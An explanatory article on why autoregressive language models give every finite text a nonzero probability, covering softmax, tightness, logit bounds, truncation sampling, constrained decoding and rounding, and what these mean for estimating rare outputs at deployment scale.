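# Nonzero probabilities in autoregressive language models and the search for rare outputs

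## What does it mean for every text to have a nonzero probability?

An autoregressive language model, the kind behind nearly all of today's chat assistants, produces text one piece at a time. At every step it computes a probability for each piece that could come next, given the text so far, and a sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities come from the softmax function, which turns any finite score into a number above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so it is above zero too. Every finite text, whether a polite refusal or a working recipe for a poison, therefore has some chance of appearing in answer to any prompt.

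Some texts have nonzero probabilities so small that nobody will ever see them. Others are unlikely enough to escape every test before release but likely enough to appear once millions of people use the model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect such texts to appear because of the scale at which models are now used.

### From scores to the probability of a text

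The pieces are tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which a neural network turns the tokens so far into a list of numbers, and a matrix then converts that list into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities.

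The softmax makes them so. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a set of university course notes, define it with a temperature τ, a positive number that the user of the model can set:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / [exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ) + … ]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the denominator sums over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries add up to 1. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is 1 below another's is about 2.7 times less likely, and a token 10 below is about 22,000 times less likely. A temperature τ below 1 widens these gaps, and one above 1 narrows them. As τ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. As τ grows, the distribution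 approaches an even spread over the vocabulary.

One more entry is necessary, because a text has to stop somewhere. The end-of-text token competes with the others at every step, and when the sampling program draws it, the output is over. The probability of a whole text then follows from the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁ x₂ … xₖ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁) · p(end | x₁ … xₖ)

The probability of a text, p(x), is the product of all the p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), with the end token counted as the last xₜ. Each factor is one softmax output, computed from the prompt, if there is one, and all the earlier tokens in the text.

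For example, suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of "the", "cat", "sat" and the end token, and its logits depend only on the previous token (a real model uses the entire text so far). The table shows invented logits and their softmax probabilities at temperature 1.

| Previous token | the | cat | sat | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 → 0.644 | 1 → 0.237 | 0 → 0.087 | −1 → 0.032 |
| the | −1 → 0.032 | 2 → 0.644 | 1 → 0.237 | 0 → 0.087 |
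| cat | 0 → 0.087 | −1 → 0.032 | 2 → 0.644 | 1 → 0.237 |
| sat | 1 → 0.237 | 0 → 0.087 | −1 → 0.032 | 2 → 0.644 |

In the first row, for instance, the exponentials of 2, 1, 0 and −1 are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. They add up to 11.48, and 7.39 divided by 11.48 is 0.644.

The text "the cat sat" takes the most likely branch four times, the last time to stop, so its probability is 0.644 × 0.644 × 0.644 × 0.644, or about 0.17. The text "sat sat the" has probability 0.087 × 0.032 × 0.237 × 0.087, or about one in 17,000. It is unlikely but possible, because no probability in the table is zero. At temperature 0.5, the same logits give "the cat sat" a probability of 0.56 and "sat sat the" a probability of about one in 16 million. This modest change in temperature makes the odd text almost a thousand times rarer, but still possible.

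Cotterell and colleagues complain that many authors leave out the last factor. Without it, the product for "the cat sat" is 0.267, which is the probability that an output begins with these three words, not that it stops after them.

### Full support, stated exactly

A model has full support if, for a given prompt, every finite sequence of tokens has a probability above zero when the sampling program draws from the model's unaltered distribution. Plain sampling means drawing in this way at temperature 1.

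The claim that every text has a nonzero probability is limited to unaltered sampling because many deployed systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which sets their probabilities to exactly zero. In the softmax itself, a token's probability can be zero only if its logit is minus infinity, as Cotterell and colleagues note.

The definition leaves out infinite sequences, which can occur even when their probability is zero. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Every particular infinite series of heads and tails has probability zero, although one of them must come up. A language model could in principle also produce an infinite sequence, by never drawing the end token. The toy model does this with probability zero. Its end token always has at least a 3.2% chance, so the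 probability that a text is still going after 1,000 tokens is below 10⁻¹⁴. Du and colleagues prove that models built on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current large language models, also produce a finite text with probability 1.

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a reader sees characters, and the same characters can come from different tokens. For example, "the" may be one token, or "t" followed by "he". Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, count hundreds of token spellings for the short string "Hello, world". The training data contain only the spelling that the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) always produces. That spelling is the most likely one for "Hello, world", but the softmax gives the others some probability too. The probability of a text is therefore the sum of the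 probabilities of all its spellings. Every text still has a nonzero probability as long as the tokenizer can encode every string, because at least one spelling has a nonzero probability and the others can only add to it.

Every text has a nonzero probability after every prompt, but in practice the size of that probability depends mostly on the prompt. A particular paragraph may have a negligible probability after a question about gardening and a probability close to 1 after a request to repeat it. A claim about a text's probability therefore needs to specify a prompt, or at least a distribution of prompts.

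### Why every long answer is improbable

So far a small probability has looked like a mark of something strange. For long texts it is no such thing.

Entropy measures how uncertain a single step is. It is the average of −log₂ p over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities p, and is measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four has 2 bits, and each row of the toy table has about 1.4 bits. If a model averages 2 bits per token over a 100-token answer, a typical answer has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁰, or 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Tossing a fair coin 200 times also always produces a sequence that had a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, so an outcome this improbable is not surprising in itself.

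Two bits is realistic for some models and too high for others. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the "branching factor", the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty as the model's average step. A branching factor of 4 equals 2 bits. On a story-writing task, one openly released model had a branching factor of 4.05 before the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It fell to 2.35 after fine-tuning on example answers, and to about 2.17 after further training on human preferences. At 2.35, a typical 100-token story has a probability of about 10⁻³⁷. On science and mathematics questions at temperature 0.6, a model that reasons at length before answering had a branching factor as low as 1.23. At that value, a typical 100-token output has a probability of about one in a billion, and such models write far more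 than 100 tokens. Yang and colleagues also dropped the least likely tokens at each step, keeping a set that held 90% of the probability, so the unaltered distributions are somewhat more spread out than these figures suggest.

The step from entropy per token to the probability of a typical text rests on a form of the law of large numbers. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) argues, with theory and experiments, that any long text a model generates must belong to a "typical set" of texts whose average negative log-probability per token is close to the average entropy. The classical theorem assumes a source whose statistics stay constant, which language models do not satisfy, so Yang and colleagues use a weaker version that averages the entropy of the model's predictions along the particular text it generates. In samples from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the two quantities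 converged as the text grew longer. So 2⁻²⁰⁰ is a fair estimate for a 100-token answer if the entropy along that answer averaged 2 bits per token, but not if the answer was mostly a quotation the model had memorized.

### A rare sequence and a rare event

If nearly every long answer is extremely improbable, we can't judge risk from the probability of a single sequence. People usually care whether an answer contains something like a usable synthesis route, a slur, or a bug, rather than about its exact wording, and a vast number of different texts could contain each of these.

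A rare event, in this sense, is a set of outputs that share some property and whose total probability is small. Its probability is a sum:

P(event | prompt) = the sum of p(y | prompt) over all outputs y that have the property

Many very unlikely answers can add up to a much more likely event. If 2¹⁸⁰ (about 10⁵⁴) different answers have the property and each has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the probability of getting any answer with the property is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A specific one of those answers, chosen in advance, will practically never appear.

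Rare kinds of output can also include texts with high individual probabilities. Dorman and colleagues studied a very small model, with about 8 million parameters, that writes simple children's stories. They asked how often it continues a story about a rhinoceros with text that is very hard to read, as scored by a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences. High scores were rare, yet a distinct group of completions with very high scores had high individual probabilities. These completions were often very repetitive, and one of them repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. Once the model has begun to repeat itself, each further repetition is very likely. Such completions are still rare overall because there are so few of them and the model is unlikely to start one. A search for strange outputs that looked only at low-probability sequences would have missed them.

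Finding the probability of a property requires a test that decides which outputs have it. A formula is enough for reading difficulty, but for most properties of interest the test is a judge, a classifier or second model that reads the output and gives a verdict. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses the example of a model writing buggy code. GPT-4 is given the code and asked whether it contains any bugs, and the output counts if the reply ends in "YES". This gives the event a definite probability but changes it slightly, from the model writing buggy code to the model writing code that GPT-4 labels buggy. A judge's occasional mistakes hardly matter for a common property. But if the true probability is one in a million, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand would produce about a thousand false hits for every real one.

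### How long until it happens

If draws are independent and each falls into the event with probability p, the expected number of draws up to and including the first hit is 1/p. To derive this, let W be the expected number. The first draw is always needed, and with probability 1 − p it misses, leaving an expected W more draws. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. The same rule applies when Vieira and colleagues want only outputs in the standard token spelling. If the model produces such an output with probability Z, drawing and discarding until one appears takes on the order of 1/Z attempts.

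The chance of at least one hit in n draws comes from the opposite case. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, all n miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

P(at least one hit in n draws) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small p this is very nearly 1 − exp(−np). With p = 10⁻⁶ the formulas give:

| Requests n | Expected hits (n × p) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
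| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

In the row for a million requests, the expected number of hits is exactly 1, but the chance of seeing at least one is only about 63%. In the other 37% of cases there are no hits, and the average is still 1 because about 26% of cases have two or more.

Real requests differ, so p varies among them. The expected number of hits is then the sum of the individual probabilities, and a few requests with a high p can contribute more to that sum than all the others combined.

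The same formulas can give very different waiting times for an event and for a single sequence. Dorman and colleagues cite a 2025 figure from Google of roughly 10¹⁵ tokens a month for its Gemini models. If all of those tokens went into 100-token answers, there would be about 10¹³ answers a month. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would then occur about ten million times a month. One exact answer with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ would take, on average, about 10⁴⁷ months to appear.

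## Why does the probability never reach zero?

An answer that would take 10⁴⁷ months to appear still has a probability above zero, because the softmax never returns zero. But a token's probability could shrink toward zero as a text gets longer, and a model could even have a nonzero chance of never stopping. Whether this can happen depends on how far apart the logits can get.

### A floor under every token

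In most current transformers, a normalisation step just before the logits are computed limits their range. The step acts on the hidden state, a list of d numbers into which the network condenses the text so far. A common form of the step, RMSNorm, divides the hidden state by the square root of its mean square, which makes its geometric length at most √d, whatever it was before. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a fixed factor learned in training, so the final length is at most √d times the largest factor.

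Each token in the vocabulary also has a fixed vector of d numbers, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. A dot product can't be larger in absolute value than the product of the two vectors' lengths. So all logits lie between −B and B, for some number B that is the same for every prompt and text.

The worst case for a token is a logit of −B when every other token has B. With V tokens in the vocabulary, this gives the floor:

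probability of token i ≥ exp(−B) / [V · exp(B)] = exp(−2B) / V

A text of n tokens, counting the end token, has a probability of at least this floor raised to the power n. At temperature τ, B/τ replaces B, so a lower temperature lowers the floor but keeps it above zero.

B usually depends on the trained weights, but some models fix it by design. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, describe a family of open models that replace each final logit z with 30 · tanh(z/30). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve whose values stay between −1 and 1. A raw logit of 10 becomes 9.65, and a raw logit of 100 becomes 29.92, so no logit ever gets past 30. With B = 30 and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, the floor is

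exp(−60) / 256,128 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³² per token.

The probability floor for a 100-token text is about 10⁻³¹⁴⁷. The typical 100-token story in the previous section had a probability of about 10⁻³⁷.

The floor is a guaranteed minimum, but a poor estimate of the probabilities the model assigns in practice. A token could reach it only if all 256,127 other tokens were at the cap, leaving the model almost completely undecided among them. If a single token is at the cap and all the others are at −30, each of the others has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻²⁷, a few hundred thousand times the floor.

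Vocabulary size affects the floor much less than the range of the logits does. The vocabulary of Meta's open Llama models grew from 32,000 tokens in version 2 to 202,048 in version 4, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). That growth lowers the floor by a factor of about 6, as would an increase in B of less than 1.

Gemma 2 would have a floor even without its cap. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports experiments that remove the cap and leave the weights unchanged. With the cap removed, the final normalisation still limits the raw logits because it is applied before they are computed, but B then depends on the weights.

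### What the training objective adds

The softmax rules out zeros whatever the model has learned. The usual training objective, the log loss, separately penalizes a zero on anything that occurs in the training text. For each token in that text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 13.8 for one in a million, and infinite for zero. A single token with a probability of zero would make the average infinite, however well the model did on everything else.

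The opposite mistake, giving probability to continuations that never occur, raises the loss only slightly. If those continuations get a share ε of the probability, 1 − ε is left for the others, which adds −ln(1 − ε) to the loss at that step, or about ε for small ε. A millionth of the probability placed on gibberish therefore adds about a millionth to the loss. Cotterell and colleagues write that the model ends up spreading probability over all possible strings so that none is missed, including strings that most readers would call gibberish.

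However, the log loss doesn't penalize a model for giving zero probability to texts that never occur in the training data. Suppose a context appears there exactly once. The loss is lowest when the token that follows has a probability of 1 and every other token has a probability of zero, so training pushes the other probabilities down. But the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong token's logit equals that token's current probability, so the push weakens in proportion as the probability falls, and no finite number of training steps takes the logit to minus infinity.

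Older language models without a softmax can assign a probability of zero. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the last few words, and in its simplest form it just counts how often each combination occurs in the training text. Its loss on that text is finite, but it gives zero probability to every combination it hasn't seen. The first new combination in another document then makes the loss infinite, so people who build these models "smooth" the counts by moving some probability to unseen combinations. A softmax model doesn't need smoothing because the softmax gives every possible next token a probability above zero, whereas the log loss only penalizes zeros on observed text.

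The KL divergence has the same asymmetry. Minimising the log loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence of the model from the data distribution, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something in the data. The reverse divergence allows such gaps and instead penalises a model for writing things that real text would not contain. Cotterell and colleagues point out that a corpus isn't enough to compute the reverse divergence, because the calculation requires the true probability of whatever the model writes. Fine-tuning introduces other objectives but normally keeps the softmax.

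### Can a model go on forever?

Even if a model gives every finite text a nonzero probability, those probabilities may add up to less than 1, with the rest going to texts that never end. Du and colleagues call a model tight if it produces an infinite sequence with probability zero.

A language model can leak, meaning that some of its probability goes to texts that never end. One such model writes only the letters a and b, and always begins with a. After an a, it writes another a with probability 0.7, writes a b with probability 0.2, and stops with probability 0.1. After a b, it can only write another b, so every text that ends consists only of a's. The probabilities of these texts add up to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.7² × 0.1 + …, which is 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third. The other two thirds go to texts that reach a b and never end.

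Du and colleagues also construct a model that leaks even though, unlike that one, it has no zeros. It is a recurrent network, an older design that carries a running state from one token to the next. At each step it either writes the letter a or stops. Its state grows by 1 with every token, so its probability of stopping after t tokens is 1/(eᵗ + 1). This is 50% at the start, then 27%, 12%, 5%, and so on. It is always positive, so every finite row of a's has a positive probability. Yet the probabilities of all finite texts add up to only 0.702, so the model never stops in about 30% of cases.

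Tightness also doesn't require full support. A model that stops with probability 0.1 at every even step and never at an odd step finishes with probability 1, but it can't produce a text with an even number of tokens, not counting the end token.

The condition for tightness concerns how quickly the probability of stopping falls. Let eₜ be the probability that a text stops at step t if it has got that far, averaged over all the texts that have. Then

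P(still going after T steps) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_T)

Since 1 − e is never more than exp(−e), this product is at most exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)). If the sum of the eₜ grows without limit, the product goes to zero and the model is tight. If the sum is finite and no eₜ equals 1, the product levels off above zero and the model leaks. The stopping probabilities in the leaking recurrent network add up to only about 0.96.

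Text can still end with probability 1 if the stopping probability approaches zero slowly enough. Du and colleagues give a second recurrent network, whose stopping probability at step t is eₜ = 1/(t + 1). The sum of these probabilities, ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, grows without limit. The probability of still going after T steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), which approaches zero, so the text ends with probability 1. Its expected length is nevertheless infinite, because the probability of very long texts falls too slowly for the average to be finite.

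Nobody can average over all texts of a given length for a real model, so Du and colleagues use a simpler test. A model is tight if its stopping probability after every text of length t − 1 is at least f(t), and the sum of f(t) over all t is infinite.

Transformers pass with a constant f. The argument follows the numbers through the network:

- The input vectors come from a finite list of tokens plus position values between −1 and 1, so their lengths have a limit.
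- An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, however many vectors it combines.
- The remaining operations are continuous functions that act on each vector separately. A continuous function turns a closed and bounded region into another closed and bounded region.
- The number of layers is fixed, so the final hidden state stays in one such region whatever the length of the text.

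The probability of stopping is a continuous and positive function on that region, so it has a minimum value ε above zero. The probability of still generating after T steps is then at most (1 − ε)ᵀ, which goes to zero as T grows. The proof doesn't need a final normalisation step, although such a step makes ε easier to compute.

A recurrent network updates its state once per token, so the number of operations grows with the text, and the state can grow too. The network is tight if the update contains a function such as tanh, which keeps the state within fixed limits. The leaking example uses a function with no upper limit.

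This guarantee is weak in practice. The floor of 3.4 × 10⁻³² on the probability of Gemma 2's end token alone limits the expected length of an answer only to about 3 × 10³¹ tokens. Real answers end sooner because the model has learned where texts usually stop.

The guarantee also covers only random draws from the model's own distribution. Du and colleagues make the two-letter model tight by letting it stop with probability 0.1 after a b. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, would still write a's forever because another a always has the highest probability.

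### Tokens that can never come first

Greedy decoding also excludes some tokens for a geometric reason. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves that some words can never be the model's most likely choice in any context. These words still have nonzero probability, so the result is consistent with full support.

The smallest example has three tokens whose vectors are single numbers: −1, 0 and 1. If the hidden state is h, their logits are −h, 0 and h. The middle token can tie for first place when h = 0, but it can never win outright, because either h or −h is larger than 0 for any other h. Its probability is

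1 / [exp(−h) + 1 + exp(h)]

which is one third at h = 0 and about 0.7% at h = 5. Plain sampling draws it regularly in the first case and occasionally in the second.

With more dimensions, the same thing happens to any token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Such a vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, so the token's logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can't be higher than all of them. Models can have this problem because they have far more tokens than dimensions. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) shows that with four tokens in two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the tokens can occur.

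The effect on probabilities can be severe in small models. Demeter and colleagues trained recurrent models on Wikipedia text and recorded the highest probability each word reached anywhere in that text. They then took the 500 words with the highest peaks inside the hull and the 500 with the highest peaks outside it. In a model with 50 dimensions, the peaks averaged 0.004% inside and 44.3% outside. The interior words were not unpredictable, since a model based on counts of three-word sequences gave them an average peak of 20.7%. With 200 dimensions, the recurrent model's interior average rose to 0.113%, and a stronger design of the same size reached 40.0%.

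Even 0.004% is one in 25,000, which is high for a rare output. Plain sampling will occasionally produce these words, although greedy decoding never will.

Larger models seem to have few such tokens or none. Demeter and colleagues used an approximate method to find interior words, so Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test, which searches for any hidden state that would rank a given token first. Of the 143 translation models they tested, 13 had tokens that could never rank first, mostly rare and garbled vocabulary entries. None of the 7 language models they tested had any. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same check found no such tokens in two more transformer language models.

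These checks covered models that are small by today's standards. Vocabularies have grown since, which makes it more likely that a token's vector lies inside the convex hull of the others. Hidden states have also become wider, which makes it less likely, because in thousands of dimensions it takes an enormous number of random points before one is likely to lie inside the hull of the rest. Learned vectors are not random, so this suggests that few tokens can never rank first but doesn't prove that there are none. Even a token that can never rank first still gets a positive probability from the softmax.

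### Output layers that do give zeros

A different output layer can give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Cotterell and colleagues describe sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016. It treats the list of logits as a point in space and returns the nearest point whose entries are all at least zero and add up to 1. To find that point, it subtracts the same threshold from every logit and replaces negative results with zero, using the threshold that makes the remaining numbers add up to 1.

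Entmax, which Peters, Niculae and Martins proposed in 2019, is a family of functions with a setting α. It is the softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. Values between 1 and 2 give zero probability to fewer tokens than sparsemax does. The table shows the results of applying three members of the family to the first row of the toy model from the previous section.

| Output layer | the (logit 2) | cat (logit 1) | sat (logit 0) | end (logit −1) |
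|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.831 | 0.169 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "sat sat the" is about one in 17,000 with softmax but exactly zero with either of the other two layers, because neither allows a text to begin with "sat". The other rows of the toy model contain the same four logits in a different order, so with sparsemax the model would always produce "the cat sat".

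Cotterell and colleagues also present the softmax as the solution to an optimisation problem, which helps explain why it never assigns a probability of zero while sparsemax can. At temperature 1, the softmax gives the probabilities that maximise the average logit plus the entropy. The entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero, so giving every token at least a little probability always increases this sum, however low the token's logit. Sparsemax replaces the entropy with a penalty on the squares of the probabilities. That penalty is flat at zero, so it doesn't offset a low logit, and a token whose logit is low enough gets a probability of exactly zero.

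Sparse layers are harder to train. If a token in the training text gets a probability of zero, the log loss is infinite, so these layers need a different loss function. Cotterell and colleagues add that sparsemax is not differentiable everywhere, so its users have to specify the gradient themselves. Nearly all current language models use the softmax, and any zeros in deployed systems come mainly from rounding and from rules that discard unlikely tokens before sampling.

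With a sparse layer, tightness is no longer certain either. Du and colleagues say their proof for transformers relies on a strictly positive softmax and doesn't carry over to sparse distributions. A sparse layer can assign zero probability to the end token and to every other token that would break a repetition. A model that reaches such a state repeats itself forever, like the two-letter model after its first b.

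## Which texts can a deployed system not produce after all?

Most of the zero probabilities in deployed systems are deliberate, because developers discard unlikely tokens to keep them from derailing the text. Others are side effects of how computers store numbers and generate random numbers.

### Decoding rules that drop tokens

Where greedy decoding keeps a single token at each step, truncation sampling keeps several, sets the rest to zero, and rescales the kept probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. Three truncation rules are common:

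- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most likely token and stops as soon as the kept probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's.

*Min-k Sampling* (2026) compares such rules at k = 20, p = 0.9 and a min-p fraction of 0.1. The table below uses the same p and min-p fraction, but sets k to 3 because the example has only eight tokens. The probabilities for the word after "The cat sat on the" are invented.

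| Next token | Plain sampling | Greedy | Top-k (3) | Min-p (0.1) | Top-p (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.46 | 1 | 0.568 | 0.517 | 0.495 |
| sofa | 0.22 | 0 | 0.272 | 0.247 | 0.237 |
| floor | 0.13 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.140 |
| roof | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| table | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.043 |
| piano | 0.035 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| moon | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| algebra | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

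Top-p includes "table" because the probabilities of the first four words add up to only 0.89, but min-p excludes it because the threshold is 0.046, a tenth of 0.46.

The rules differ more when the distribution is very peaked or very flat. If one token has 99% of the probability, top-p and min-p at these settings leave only that token. Top-k with k = 20 also keeps 19 alternatives, even if each has a probability of one in a million. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, top-k drops 980 of them, top-p drops 100, and min-p drops none.

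*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that roughly a dozen truncation rules are in use. Almost all of them keep only the most likely tokens, so for any two of these rules at a given step, one kept set contains the other. One exception is locally typical sampling, which prefers tokens whose −log p is close to the entropy of the distribution at that step. At a strict setting, it dropped the most likely token at 8.8% of steps.

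Truncation removes some sensible tokens. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and checked whether truncation would have kept each token. Top-k would have removed 18.1% of the tokens at k = 10 and 8.1% at k = 50. Top-p would have removed 8.0% at p = 0.9 and 3.9% at p = 0.95.

A system cannot produce a text if its sampling method removes even one of the tokens needed. If top-p at 0.9 removed each token of a human-written passage independently with a probability of 8%, the chance that a 100-token passage could still be produced would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,200. This figure is rough because, as Garcés Arias and colleagues caution, exclusions within a passage can depend on each other.

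They also point out that software can apply truncation by default on top of the settings a user chooses. A tester who sets the temperature to 1 and changes nothing else may therefore still be sampling with truncation, and would then never see the texts it excludes.

### Rare behaviours made of likely tokens

Truncation acts on one token at a time, so its effect on a rare behaviour depends on where the small probability comes from.

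Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a refusal that begins with "I", except that one time in a million it begins with "Sure" and complies. Top-p and min-p remove "Sure", so the model can no longer comply this way. Top-k with k = 20 may keep it, because "Sure" could well be among the 20 most likely tokens. Even without "Sure", the model might comply in a response that begins with "I can".

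Now suppose the behaviour depends on 20 steps. At each step, two tokens are equally likely and only one leads towards the behaviour. The probability of the behaviour is (1/2)²⁰, again about one in a million. But top-k, top-p and min-p keep both tokens at every step, so the behaviour is exactly as likely as under plain sampling.

Truncation can even make a behaviour more likely, because rescaling raises the probability of every kept token. If the kept tokens hold 95% of the probability at each of 100 steps, any text made only of kept tokens becomes 1/0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 170, times as likely.

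Khanbayov and Kurban provide some evidence on how much the choice of rule affects outcomes. They ran pairs of rules on the same random draws, so both rules produced the same text until a draw landed on a token that only the wider rule kept. In the table above, top-p and min-p differ only on "table", so they would choose different tokens at 4.3% of steps with those probabilities. On 200 school maths problems, a small model's answers under min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 diverged within 256 tokens in 73% of cases, and within 1,024 tokens in 93.5%. But accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points in the eight pairs of rules for which they compared it.

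The choice of rule changed the wording of most answers but hardly affected whether they were correct, probably because many wordings lead to the same result. A harmful outcome that many wordings can express should also be hard to remove by changing the rule. However, correct answers to maths problems are common, and the experiments did not cover rare or harmful outcomes.

### Answers that never end

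Truncation, like greedy decoding, can keep a tight model from ever stopping. Suppose the end token has a probability of 1% at every step and one other token has 99%. Plain sampling stops after 100 tokens on average. Top-p at 0.9 removes the end token every time, so the output never stops.

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that generation can run forever under any decoding rule that always drops at least one token. They constructed a tight recurrent network that ranks the end token last at every step, so even a rule that drops only the least likely token never stops.

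They also measured how often trained models failed to stop, by counting outputs that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. With greedy decoding, 12.35% of outputs from a simple recurrent network reached that limit, as did 1.53% from an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent design. With top-p at the very strict setting of 0.2, the rates were 0.06% and 0.13% respectively. Every output from plain sampling ended before the limit. When they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, a transformer, on Wikipedia text and used greedy decoding, 37.91% of its outputs failed to stop within 500 tokens.

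A finite test can't show that an output would never have ended, and these models are tiny by current standards. The proof still applies to any decoding rule that can drop the end token. Welleck and colleagues' simplest remedy is to keep the end token in the allowed set at every step. If the hidden state is bounded and the rule never lowers the probability the model gives the end token, the output ends with probability 1.

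Deployed systems usually also limit the number of tokens in an answer, which cuts off endless outputs and gives any text over the limit a probability of zero.

### Masks that enforce a format

Some applications need outputs in a fixed format, such as one that another program can read. Constrained decoding guarantees the format with a mask. Before each draw, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted text and sets the logits of all others to minus infinity. The softmax then assigns the masked tokens zero probability and distributes all the probability among the allowed tokens.

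A mask can change the relative probabilities of the texts it permits. Suppose an application allows only the answers "No" and "I agree". Without a mask, the model begins with "No" 10% of the time and with "I" 90% of the time. After "I", it nearly always continues with "refuse", and "agree" has a probability of only 1%. The table compares two ways of enforcing the format.

| Answer | No constraint | Discard forbidden answers and retry | Mask at each step |
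|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |
| I agree | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| Anything else | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

The mask allows "I" at the first step because an allowed answer begins with it. At the second step, "agree" is the only allowed word, so its probability rises from 1% to 100%. An answer the model would otherwise give less than 1% of the time becomes the usual one.

Vieira and colleagues call this effect warping. They correct it by weighting each masked sample by the product of the total probability that the mask left at each step. Here "I agree" gets a weight of 0.01 and "No" a weight of 1, which restores the proportions in the middle column. Warping is small when the mask removes little probability at each step. Truncation also warps the distribution, because it rescales the remaining probabilities after every cut.

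How much a mask contributes to safety depends on what the format permits. A system that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't write a synthesis route, however many times people ask. A format with a free-text field gives no such protection, because the field can hold the same harmful text as an unconstrained answer.

### Rounding and random numbers

Even without truncation or masks, rounding can turn a positive probability into zero. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials, which leaves the softmax unchanged. A token whose logit is g below the largest then gets exp(−g), which rounds to zero if it is too small for the number format.

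Each cutoff follows from the smallest positive number the format can represent. In 32-bit floating point, that number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so exp(−g) becomes zero once g exceeds about 103, or about 87 on hardware that treats the tiniest values as zero. In the standard 16-bit format, it is 2⁻²⁴, and the cutoff is about 17. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has nearly the same range as the 32-bit format but less precision, and its cutoff is about 92.

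The 32-bit cutoff has no practical effect, since nobody will ever see a token with a probability of exp(−103), or about 10⁻⁴⁵. A probability that low can't occur in Gemma 2, because the cap on the logits keeps them within 60 of each other. A logit gap of 17 corresponds to about one in 24 million, and a service that generates 10¹⁵ tokens a month could well produce tokens that unlikely.

The probability of a whole text can also be too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. A typical 100-token answer, at 2 bits per token, has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is already below the limit. The system can still produce it, because the sampling program uses only the probabilities of single steps. To calculate the probability of the whole text, people add up the logarithms of those probabilities instead.

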